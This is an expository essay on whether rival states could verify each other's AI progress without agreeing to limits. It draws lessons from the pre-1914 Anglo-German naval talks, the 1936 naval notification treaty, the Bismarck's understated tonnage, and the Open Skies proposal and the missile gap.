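# Verifying Rival States' AI Progress Without Limiting It

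## What it means to verify AI progress without restricting it

Under verification without restriction, rival states let each other check facts about their weapons or technical programmes, but neither accepts a limit on what it may build. In artificial intelligence, this would let the United States and China learn how far each other's most advanced projects have come. Most proposals for AI arms control call for both a limit on development and a way to check it. States have tried verification without limits before, in arrangements involving battleships, aerial photography and nuclear plants.

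A handful of American companies build most of the most capable AI models, and Chinese developers are not far behind. Developers train a large neural network on text and then have it practise hard problems by trial and error, a method that has already changed computer programming. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same collection, assumed that AI with general reasoning ability was 15 to 30 years away. Progress by late 2026 is much closer to Brundage's forecast. Since two specialists with the same public evidence differed by more than a decade, a government assessing a rival's secret project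 should expect to do worse.

States find it hard to agree on binding limits for such a technology. They usually prefer to limit arms in which somebody else has the advantage, as Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003) observe in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon from the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two arms control scholars in the Kreps and colleagues collection, place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because civilian and military AI run on much the same technology, so any check strong enough to enforce a limit would expose military and economic secrets. Governments have failed to agree even on less intrusive checks. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty signed later that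 year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Washington is negotiating nuclear limits with neither Moscow nor Beijing, and the three leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 produced only a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks. Washington and Beijing also entered a dialogue on AI in 2026.

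### The terms

Arms control covers measures by which states constrain their weapons or military activities. According to Tulliu and Schmalberger, it lowers the risk of unintended war by helping adversaries judge each other's intentions more accurately and by narrowing their military options. Restrictions narrow those options through agreed limits or bans on what a state may build, train or deploy, where "training" means the computation that produces an AI model. Verification without restriction is meant only to help states judge each other's intentions more accurately.

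Verification usually means monitoring a state's conduct and assessing whether it complies with an agreement. If the agreement sets no limit, inspectors instead check the accuracy of declarations, which are formal statements by one state to another about, say, its chips or its models. A state under a limit has reason to hide any excess, but inspectors checking declarations have to catch both a state that understates its progress to lull a rival and one that overstates it to frighten a rival.

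A state can do some of the checking without its rival's cooperation, using national technical means. These are the state's own monitoring tools, chiefly satellites, along with radars and seismic sensors. The phrase appeared in the American-Soviet arms agreements of 1972. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts that the two governments agreed to verify those agreements with their own equipment, without on-site inspections, and promised not to interfere with each other's equipment.

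A confidence-building measure is a step that reduces the fear of surprise without limiting forces. One example is the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Another is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, under which European states, the United States and Canada gave 21 days' notice of any military manoeuvre with 25,000 or more troops. In 1986 the Stockholm Document lowered that threshold to 13,000 and added verification through inspections that the host could not refuse. The United Nations uses the term more loosely. The catalogue in *Military confidence building measures*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, also lists caps on exercises and troop movements, which are restrictions.

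### Four combinations of limits and checks

Restriction and verification are separate choices, and states have made them in every combination.

| | **No agreed verification** | **Agreed verification or reporting** |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed limit** | Moscow Treaty (2002) | New START (2011–2026) |
| **No agreed limit** | An unregulated race, such as the American-Soviet nuclear rivalry before the hotline | UN Register of Conventional Arms (1991), which collects reports but does not check them |

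New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, combined a limit with verification. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. The two sides traded data regularly and, before the COVID-19 pandemic, carried out eighteen inspection visits a year, according to *Nukes Without Limits?*, a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but verification had stopped years earlier. According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, both governments halted inspections during the pandemic, Russia rebuffed American efforts to restart them in 2022, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 while promising to respect the limits. American officials detected no Russian breakout afterwards, but they reported three years in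 a row that without inspections they could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

In that last phase New START resembled the Moscow Treaty, which never had verification of its own. The *Moscow Treaty* (2002) required the United States and Russia each to cut their strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, but none of its five short articles deals with inspection. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* adds that Moscow never publicly stated which warheads it counted. The two sides planned to rely on inspections under an older treaty, START I, but that treaty lapsed in December 2009, three years before the new limit was due to take effect.

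The UN Register of Conventional Arms sets no limits on weapons. Every year the UN asks its members to report their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and four other categories of major weapon. UNODA counts 175 states that have reported at least once since 1991, and estimates that the reports cover about 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume. Reporting is voluntary and nobody inspects anything, so the Register is more an example of transparency than of verification, though an exporter's figures should match the importer's, which allows a rough cross-check. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies is a purer example of verification without limits. It caps no weapons, but lets its members fly over one another's territory with agreed cameras and sensors on as little as 72 hours' notice.

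In an unregulated race, states have no limits or agreed checks and can monitor each other only through national technical means and spies. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly in that position until they agreed to set up a hotline, which Tulliu and Schmalberger call the first arms control agreement between the two countries.

### What "how far advanced" can mean

New START inspectors had a comparatively easy task. Each side listed the number of warheads on each of its missiles, and the inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design as long as the number remained evident, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Warheads are discrete objects, and both governments wanted to know how many there were. An AI project has nothing as easy to count, and its progress can mean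 at least four different things.

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, is the nearest equivalent to a missile. Analysts count it in chips or in arithmetic operations. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips in one or more data centres, along with a lot of electricity and cooling, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. A missile in its silo has one purpose, but Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so counting chips does not show what they are being used for. A monitor would want records of chip use and network traffic to find out, but these also show how a laboratory organises its work. A state could also split a training run across several firms or countries. And developers can now raise a finished model's abilities by giving it more computation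 while it answers, which involves no new training run to detect.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that yield the same ability from less compute. A simple model shows the trouble it causes. Let C be the compute that goes into a training run and A the efficiency of the methods relative to some base year. The strength of the resulting model then depends roughly on the product

E = A × C,

which researchers often call effective compute. Suppose one country trains with 4 units of compute and base-year methods (A = 1), while its rival has 2 units and methods three times as efficient (A = 3). An inspector who counts chips perfectly will report that the first country leads two to one. In effective compute it trails, 4 to 6. The same arithmetic wears away any fixed threshold: if A doubles, a run just under the line produces twice the effective compute it did before. Satellites cannot photograph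 A, which consists of code and of what researchers know. A state could prove its efficiency by explaining its methods, but then the rival would have them too.

A government probably most wants to know how capable the other side's best model is, including models that the developer has not released. Public tests cover only released models. Brundage notes that AI companies once held finished models back for many months and that competition had since shortened the wait, so the gap between the best public model and the best private one varies. Ability also has no natural unit. A model may excel at programming and do poorly at something else, and its score depends on the tools and time that testers allow. Models can also be stolen, since anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Brundage judges that leading companies are far from able to keep sophisticated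 state attackers from stealing such assets. Unlike a missile fleet, a country's AI capability can therefore advance in an afternoon by as much as it otherwise would have in a year.

The share of AI research that AI itself carries out indicates how fast a project is advancing more than how advanced it already is. If two projects have equally good models today but only one has handed much of its experimental work to AI systems, that one will pull ahead. Even the developer may not have a good figure for this share. The proportion of code that AI writes is easy to record, but it is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes, since people may still choose the experiments or wait for chips to run them. An outsider can't determine the share from the hardware either, because a chip running a model for a paying customer looks much like one running the same model for the laboratory's own researchers.

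### The argument for information alone, and the doubt

The case for sharing information without imposing limits starts from an argument that Kreps's chapter takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's preparations are defensive or offensive assumes the worst and builds up its own forces. The rival does the same, and each may come to think it safer to strike now than to face a stronger opponent later. Kreps's example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This history is only suggestive, because all three crises had political causes that exchanging data would not have removed.

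Michael Elliott represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations. He told CFR that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen from a narrow figure to a range of possibilities, and commanders then "probably ask for more stuff". Planners prepare for the top of the range, so a wider range costs money even if the rival has done nothing new. The same logic applies to AI. If American analysts place a Chinese project anywhere between a year behind and three months ahead, a cautious government will act as though it were three months ahead, and may rush its own laboratories.

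Daley adds that a state that learns late of a rival's advance has to mobilise in an emergency. Early warning spares it that without requiring either side to stop. He argues that such a bargain makes sense only if both sides expect development to continue, neither believes that a small temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and the disadvantages of emergency mobilisation outweigh the benefits of concealment.

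Those conditions may not hold. Daley concedes that if a large enough lead in AI brings a durable and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to join, because warning gives the laggard time to respond. Kreps also warns that a state that reveals its progress while its rival conceals may end up worse off than if it had kept quiet. Information can do harm even when both sides are honest. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and that fear of a rival on the verge of a disarming capability could motivate a preventive attack. Verified figures could calm that fear if they show that the rival is well short of such a capability. If they show that it is close, they confirm the fear, indicate how soon the rival will get there and perhaps, where the declarations cover data centres,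 identify targets for an attack. Governments would have to agree to the exchange before knowing what the figures would show.

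## Exchanging warship building plans, 1909 to 1939

In April 1911 William Peel, a British member of parliament, asked what purpose it would serve to exchange shipbuilding information with Germany when the German chancellor had just rejected any limit on armaments. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, replied that if an exchange removed distrust, it would also help to reduce spending, according to Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates. Britain and Germany discussed such an exchange for years but never signed an agreement. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States included an exchange of shipbuilding information in the Second London Naval Treaty, and a year later Britain extended it to Germany.

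### The British-German talks

Germany built its battleships on a timetable set by law. Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* describes how Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the German naval secretary, enlarged the programme in stages, until a 1908 law provided for four large ships a year for four years, then two a year. Most were to be dreadnoughts, a type of battleship Britain had introduced in 1906, which made all earlier designs obsolete. Britain decided its own programme one year at a time and ordered only two large ships for 1908.

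Late in 1908 the British government received reports that Germany was building warships ahead of schedule. In November, German yards were reportedly assembling materials for ships that they were not due to start until April 1909, according to Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told Parliament in March 1909 that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, said Germany would certainly have thirteen dreadnoughts and might have seventeen. He asked for four new ships and for the power to order four more if Germany did speed up. The opposition wanted to order all eight at once.

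Germany responded with assurances, which Grey reported in the debate of 29 March 1909, recorded in Hansard's *Vote of Censure*. Germany said it did not intend to accelerate construction and would not have thirteen dreadnoughts in service before the end of 1912. It admitted promising two contracts early and gave dates for those ships. Grey accepted these assurances as sincere but noted that Germany could change its mind. He added that it had disclosed nothing about design, and that three or four ships of a new type might cancel out a British lead in numbers. Germany could also, he said, stockpile gun mountings for ships not yet begun, which would keep its word while giving it the ability to accelerate later.

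Grey suggested that the two admiralties tell each other directly what they were spending and how far their ships had progressed. The information could go through the naval officers posted as attachés in each other's capitals. He thought that figures relayed through two foreign ministries and an ambassador would never settle doubts about the speed of building. The attachés could also have checked the figures. Keefer (2011), in *Great Britain and naval arms control*, argues that warships suited inspection by attachés because they took a long time to build and were easy to verify. Gun mountings were harder to check. The historian Woodward describes British fears that the arms maker Krupp might accumulate material in advance and then work at full pressure. An attaché who visited only the shipyards would have missed this.

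The German assurances proved largely true. Sondhaus finds that the yards collected materials early for two ships but began only one ahead of schedule, by a month. Britain built the four extra ships anyway. According to Hansard, John Dillon, an Irish member of parliament who opposed the naval increases, complained in July 1910 that Asquith had professed complete belief in Germany's good faith and then ordered ships in case Germany broke its word. Grey had said in advance that a lack of information might itself be a reason to build, and that the government would resolve any doubt in favour of national safety. A check on German yards might therefore have saved Britain the cost of four battleships. But Sondhaus also ties the British response closely to domestic politics. Conservative newspapers were demanding seven ships a year in February 1908, well before the reports of acceleration, so better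 information would not have ended their demands.

The effort to arrange an exchange began badly. Captain Hugh Watson, who became attaché in Berlin in August 1910, told every senior officer and official he met that an agreement was possible. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) recounts that the Foreign Office reprimanded him for interfering in politics and the Admiralty disowned him, although the navy minister had authorised some of the notes he put to Tirpitz. Some information passed between the governments without a treaty, and by February 1911 McKenna had official delivery dates for the German ships, according to Hansard (1911). That April he announced that the two countries had agreed in principle to an exchange, as the Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911) reported from London.

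The two governments had not settled what to exchange, or when. Peel asked whether the exchange would come before or after Parliament received the year's naval budget, and Hansard (1911) records that the government would not say. Exchanging plans before voting the money would have let each side adjust its programme to the other's, while exchanging them afterwards would mostly have confirmed what the budgets already showed. In January 1912 Churchill (1912), who had succeeded McKenna, advised Grey to delay answering a German proposal until after the German elections. Hansard (1912) records that in April he told the Commons negotiations were still in progress, but would not say whether they covered planned ships or only those under construction. The two governments never reached an agreement.

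Part of the trouble was timing. In the summer of 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco, and the crisis that followed deepened British distrust. Another obstacle was that Tirpitz, according to Sondhaus, believed Germany must refuse to negotiate until its fleet was complete, and expected the expense of staying ahead to force Britain to come to terms. His colleague Vice Admiral Capelle (1911), in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet*, reasoned that if Britain ruled out both war and an arms race, "all that remains is an agreement". Reassuring the British about the pace of German building would have eased the pressure on them to reach one.

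An accurate account of the German programme could also have misled Britain. Grey told Parliament that British superiority would grow once German output dropped, as Germany's navy law provided. Sondhaus shows that Tirpitz never intended to let output drop and was secretly planning another navy law to keep it up. British attachés could have correctly counted every ship under construction and still not known about this plan.

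### The notification system of 1936

Treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the total strength of the main navies. Both were to expire at the end of 1936. Japan left the conference on a replacement after the other powers refused it equality. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that did not limit the size of their fleets.

They kept limits on individual ships. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* allowed a battleship no more than 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, with a rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers refused to conform, as Japan did. It capped aircraft carriers at 23,000 tons and submarines at 2,000, and suspended the building of heavy cruisers until 1943. The treaty is therefore only partly an example of exchange without restriction, though a government could build as many 35,000-ton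 battleships as it liked if it gave notice in the following way:

1. In the first four months of each year, the government sent the other parties its annual programme. This stated how many ships of each category it would build and the calibre of each ship's largest gun.
2. At least four months before laying a keel, it sent the ship's particulars. These included displacement, length, beam (width), draught (depth below the waterline), engine power, speed, fuel and guns.
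3. It then waited until four months had passed since both the programme and the particulars had reached every other party. If it made an important change to the design in the meantime, the four months started again.
4. It reported the date of the keel-laying as soon as possible afterwards, and sent the particulars of the finished ship within a month of completion. Every January it also reported important alterations.

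The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so a government that delivered both documents on 30 April could lay the keel on 28 August. If it then reported a change in displacement on 1 July, it had to wait until 29 October.

A government could read its rivals' programmes in January and send its own in April, but it would then start building later. Once it had declared a programme, it had less room to react. The treaty let it depart from the programme after three months' notice if a change of circumstances affected its security, but a rival's lawful building did not count as such a change. A government alarmed by another's plans would usually have had to wait until the following year's programme to respond. This slowed governments' reactions to one another without limiting how many battleships they eventually built.

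Four months' notice was useful mainly because battleships took years to build. Germany laid down the battleship Bismarck on 1 July 1936, and it entered service on 24 August 1940, according to Academic.ru's *German battleship Bismarck*. Notice four months before construction began would have given a rival about four and a half years' warning of the finished ship. A similar declaration could give far less warning for an AI training run that lasts only months.

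None of the treaty's 32 articles provided for inspection. The parties exchanged their figures in confidence and had to rely on attachés and intelligence officers to find any errors. They evidently valued the exchange for its own sake, since they said in an additional protocol that they hoped it would continue after the treaty expired.

### The Bismarck's missing tonnage

Germany had started rebuilding its navy, and in the *Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1935), an exchange of notes dated 18 June, Britain accepted a German fleet up to 35 per cent as strong as its own. The London treaty of 1936 was open only to countries that had signed the 1930 one, and Germany had not. Britain therefore made a separate agreement with Germany in July 1937, which adopted the 1936 treaty's limits on individual ships and its exchange of building information.

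Germany listed the Bismarck at 35,000 tons, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Cruise of the Bismarck* notes. That was the treaty limit. NavWeaps puts the true figure at 41,673 tons, measured as the treaty required, with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but no fuel. The popular history site Weapons and Warfare gives further details of what Germany told Britain in July 1936. They compare with the finished ship as follows.

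| | Declared, July 1936 | As built | Excess over declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement (tons) | 35,000 | 41,673 | 19% |
| Beam (feet) | 118 | 118.1 | about 0 |
| Draught (feet) | 26 | 28.5 | 10% |
| Main guns (inches) | 14.8 | 15 | 1% |

Germany understated the displacement by 6,673 tons, or 16 per cent of the true figure. Academic.ru gives a slightly lower true displacement of about 41,000 tons, which would make the gap about 6,000 tons.

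The false draught made the false tonnage more believable. A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so for a hull of a given length, beam and shape, weight rises roughly in proportion to draught. At the declared draught, the Bismarck's hull would have displaced about

41,673 × 26 / 28.54 ≈ 38,000 tons.

This accounts for about 3,700 of the missing tons. A naval architect who had the correct length might have wondered about the other 3,000, although a slimmer hull would have explained them. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Royal Navy's chief designer concluded from the broad beam and shallow draught that Germany intended to use the ship in the Baltic, against Russia.

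According to the same account, some British naval intelligence officers argued by early 1937 that the Germans were probably lying and that the ship was larger and deeper than declared. The account is a thin source, but Maiolo's *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (1996), a study of the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy from 1936 to 1939, takes its title from the same suspicion. Britain therefore had some warning more than three years before the Bismarck entered service. Acting on it would have been awkward for a government trying to appease Hitler.

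An accurate figure might have changed British plans. If a country outside the 1936 treaty built a ship that broke the limits, the treaty allowed each party to exceed them too, after three months of notice and consultation. Germany denied Britain that justification by declaring 35,000 tons, and also saved tonnage under the 35 per cent quota. But a larger design would probably have delayed Britain's own new battleships, the first of which it laid down on 1 January 1937, six months after receiving the German figures. The extra tonnage made little difference in the war. British ships and aircraft sank the Bismarck in May 1941, nine months after it entered service.

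Japan, by contrast, declined to answer when the three signatories asked in February 1938 whether it was building battleships larger than 35,000 tons. It was in fact building much larger ones. The signatories then raised their own limit to 45,000 tons that June, and American designers began work on the 45,000-ton Iowa class the same year, according to the encyclopedia article *Second London Naval Treaty*. Germany thus gained more from its false declaration than Japan did from refusing to answer.

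Germany understated the tonnage mainly because of the treaty limit. If the two countries had agreed only to exchange information, a 41,673-ton battleship would have broken no rule. But Germany was also trying to catch up with a stronger navy, and an honest figure could have prompted Britain to build larger ships even without a limit. According to the International Maritime Museum Hamburg's *Battleship Bismarck sunk 80 years ago* (2021), the German navy chose a displacement of 41,000 tons in May 1935, a month before the first agreement with Britain.

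Inspectors would have needed good access to expose the false displacement Germany declared for the Bismarck. They could have measured the beam on the slipway, but Germany had declared that correctly. To check the displacement directly, they would have had to read the finished ship's draught afloat and know how much fuel it carried, and the ship was not finished until Britain and Germany were at war. To catch the false figure earlier, they would have had to see the drawings or the armour orders, which any navy would want to keep secret. Hitler renounced the naval agreement in April 1939, and Germany stopped exchanging building information at the same time.

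## Open Skies and the missile gap

In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr (1950) called for "an open world" in which every country would know about every other country's technical projects and military preparations. He was proposing a far wider exchange than the shipbuilding figures Germany had stopped sending Britain eleven years earlier.

Bohr had been associated with the American-British atomic bomb project during the war, and much of the letter reproduces memoranda he had sent to American leaders. In July 1944 he warned President Roosevelt that a temporary lead in atomic weapons might matter less than the permanent danger if other countries built them in secret. Preventing that would require states to be open about their industry and armed forces, which Bohr thought they would accept only in return for a guarantee of common security. By 1948 the United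 Nations' talks on controlling atomic energy were failing, and Bohr now advised the American secretary of state to offer mutual openness straight away, before any agreement on control, in the hope that it would create enough trust to reach one.

He thought the leading country should go first because it had the most valuable information to share. He expected the offer to do some good even if the other side refused, since a refusal would look like a confession of weakness. But he had warned in 1945 that an offer made after rivals had begun serious preparations could look like an attempt at coercion.

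Bohr admitted that openness would demand more of some countries than of others. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he knew an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, and had wanted to approach Moscow while it was still a wartime ally. The Soviet Union already had its own bomb when he published his letter, and the Korean War began sixteen days after that. AI was among the topics at the University of Copenhagen's *Open World Conference 2025* (2025), held for the letter's 75th anniversary. Some writers now propose opening AI research to rivals.

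### Eisenhower's offer

President Eisenhower made a narrower proposal at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955) suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments, and that each then let the other photograph its territory from the air as much as it liked. Neither would have to give up any weapons, although Eisenhower called the plan "but a beginning" and hoped it would lead to disarmament.

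He started with information because he did not think anyone could verify a ban. American researchers had found no inspection method that could confirm a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. Aerial photographs could at least reduce the danger of a surprise attack. A country planning one would have to ready bombers and airfields, and the photographs could show many of those preparations.

The offer was also a move in a propaganda contest. John Foster Dulles described the coming proposal as a challenge that might surprise the Soviets in a telegram from Geneva, published by the Office of the Historian as *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*. The study *Open Skies* finds that Washington meant to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and, if Moscow agreed, to lift the secrecy around the Soviet armed forces.

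The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, responded the same day by repeating his government's plan for inspectors on the ground at large ports and railway junctions, according to an American chronology published by the advocacy group ICAAD. The chronology also records that in November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said Moscow would consider aerial photography only at "the concluding stage" of disarmament. Washington wanted aerial inspection to come before arms limits.

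Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told him after the session that the plan was simply a way to spy on the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had a point, because anyone could buy a good map of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers, whereas foreigners could not enter most of the Soviet Union. The same number of flights would therefore have taught the Americans far more than the Soviets, including the locations of bombing targets.

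Khrushchev also had weakness to hide. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali described how the Soviet air force misled Western attachés at a 1955 air show. It flew the same bombers past them several times in a long loop, and the attachés counted them as new each time. Naftali argues that Soviet leaders knew they were behind and feared the United States would exploit it. The aerial photographs Eisenhower proposed would have shown how few bombers there were.

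The Hindustan Standard, a New Delhi newspaper, objected that photographs could have no practical bearing on war or peace until the powers agreed on disarmament, according to Time's *Ike's Proposal*. Over the next six years, the United States took the photographs without permission, which provided a rough test of that claim.

### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Meanwhile, American rockets were failing in public. In a Senate speech on 14 August 1958, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile-lag period" in which Soviet missiles would far outclass American ones, and said the danger would be greatest between 1960 and 1964 (Kennedy, 1958). The fear, the journalist Fred Kaplan told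 a JFK Library audience, was that a few hundred Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on their airfields and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

Khrushchev encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. But the first Soviet model was so unwieldy that the military deployed it at only one operational base, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published with the CIA. Khrushchev could also find out how well the bluff was working. The historian John Prados, another member of the JFK Library panel, said that the Soviet Union had recruited an American colonel with access to the secret estimates of Soviet strength.

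Those estimates rested on little evidence. The U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. It photographed the missile test ranges but could not cover most of the places where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly to improve the chances of arms control. The flights later resumed but ended after a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 in May 1960.

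Bird and Bird describe the difficulty as proving a negative. A single photograph of a launch site proves that missiles exist, but analysts who want to rule out a large hidden force have to examine everywhere it could be. Until they could do that, each organisation made its own assumptions about what it had not seen. The Air Force, which would receive much of the money for new American missiles, gave the highest figures. Prados reports that the analysts did not lower their forecast when Soviet missile testing stopped for more than six months.

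Eisenhower had better information than his critics, but he could not publish it without revealing how he had obtained it. Early in 1960 Senator Stuart Symington asked the CIA director, Allen Dulles, about the latest secret estimate, but Dulles refused to disclose it. Prados recounts that Symington then asked Dulles to divide 36 by 12, and the next day's newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had three times as many ICBMs as the United States.

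The new information came mainly from Corona, the first American spy satellite programme. Its first fully successful flight, in August 1960, yielded more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Over the following year, satellite photographs showed that many suspected missile bases were still under construction or were not missile bases at all. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for Western intelligence, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

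On 21 September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The estimate appears in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). In the following table, the earlier forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum from May. The June figure comes from a later American assessment, also published by the Office of the Historian, whose drafters already thought the figure too high.

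| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | not given here |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The true number in 1961 was four, according to both Kaplan and Prados. The CIA's forecast from the year before was more than 37 times that number, and even the September estimate was at least twice as high. The agencies still had good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where they thought missiles were most likely to be. Of the five confirmed or possible missile complexes they had found, two were in places nobody had suspected. The same photographs supported the estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range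 missiles, which could reach Western Europe but not the United States.

The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, partly because he thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, 1961). But Khrushchev was behaving aggressively over Berlin in part to create that impression, so the intelligence chief was treating a bluff as evidence that the missiles existed.

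Better information had a mixed effect on American spending. After Sputnik, the United States had begun or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and Bird and Bird credit the September estimate with putting procurement in 1962 and 1963 on a more rational basis. But the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Roswell Gilpatric, deputy secretary of defence at the time, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the Air Force had initially wanted several thousand and later asked for 2,000. Naftali told the JFK Library audience that President Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why the country needed so many. McNamara gave a political reason, that nobody wanted to risk the Soviet Union starting a large programme that would put the United States behind four years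 later. Satellites, like attachés in a shipyard, could count existing weapons but could not show what a government might build over the next four years.

### Telling Moscow

Senior officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap favoured the United States, as Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH. Khrushchev was then threatening to end Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Western troops could not hold the city without the threat of nuclear war, so he could press harder if everyone believed he had more missiles than the United States.

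Gilpatric publicly contradicted that belief on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. He listed 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, as excerpted in Time's *Our Real Strength*. He said that the United States could answer a Soviet surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. He did not mention satellites, but he said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts, as quoted in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*. The government kept the Corona photographs themselves secret until 1995, when Vice President Al Gore unveiled the first of them, according to a CIA collection of documents (1995).

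Kennedy read the speech in advance, and the secretary of state made changes to it. Gilpatric said the administration wanted to warn Moscow over Berlin and to persuade the European allies to build up their conventional forces. The speech seems to have helped with the allies, whose defence ministers he found easier to negotiate with afterwards.

Naftali argues that the speech made matters worse in Moscow. Khrushchev told the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner council, that war was now possible and that the Americans were using threats just as he had been. He could no longer frighten the Americans with imaginary missiles, so he decided to put pressure on them around the world. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He finds it odd that nobody in Kennedy's administration suggested telling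 Khrushchev privately, since the president and his brother had a secret channel to him.

The missile numbers make this account plausible. The Soviet Union was short of ICBMs but had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and putting some in Cuba would partly make up for the shortage. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, writes in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1988) that the Soviets planned to deploy 24 launchers for one type of missile and 16 for another. That would have put 40 launchers within reach of American cities. A year earlier, American analysts had estimated that the whole Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers with that reach. Garthoff also reports that many Soviet officials privately conceded that the main purpose of the deployment was to offset the American lead.

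This explains why Khrushchev might have wanted missiles in Cuba, but it doesn't show that he wanted them because the Americans had exposed his weakness. The imbalance would have existed without Gilpatric's speech, and it was growing as new American missiles entered service. Garthoff's sources place Khrushchev's first discussion of the idea in late April or early May 1962, six months after the speech. One source thought it followed a conversation in which the defence minister had pointed across the Black Sea towards the American missiles in Turkey.

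Other explanations do not involve the missile balance. Sergo Mikoyan, whose father was in the Soviet leadership, emphasised the defence of Cuba against an American invasion. The Presidium's notes for 21 May list the proposal under the question of how to help Cuba. Philip Zelikow, a historian who has also served in government, thinks this was mostly a cover story (*"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*, 2018). Neither the Cubans nor the Soviet military had asked for the missiles, and Kennedy had decided in March against invading. Zelikow points instead to Berlin. Khrushchev was preparing a final demand on the city for November 1962, when he expected the missiles to be ready. Zelikow acknowledges that no document records Khrushchev linking the two plans, but the same few leaders managed both and discussed them at the same meeting on 1 July.

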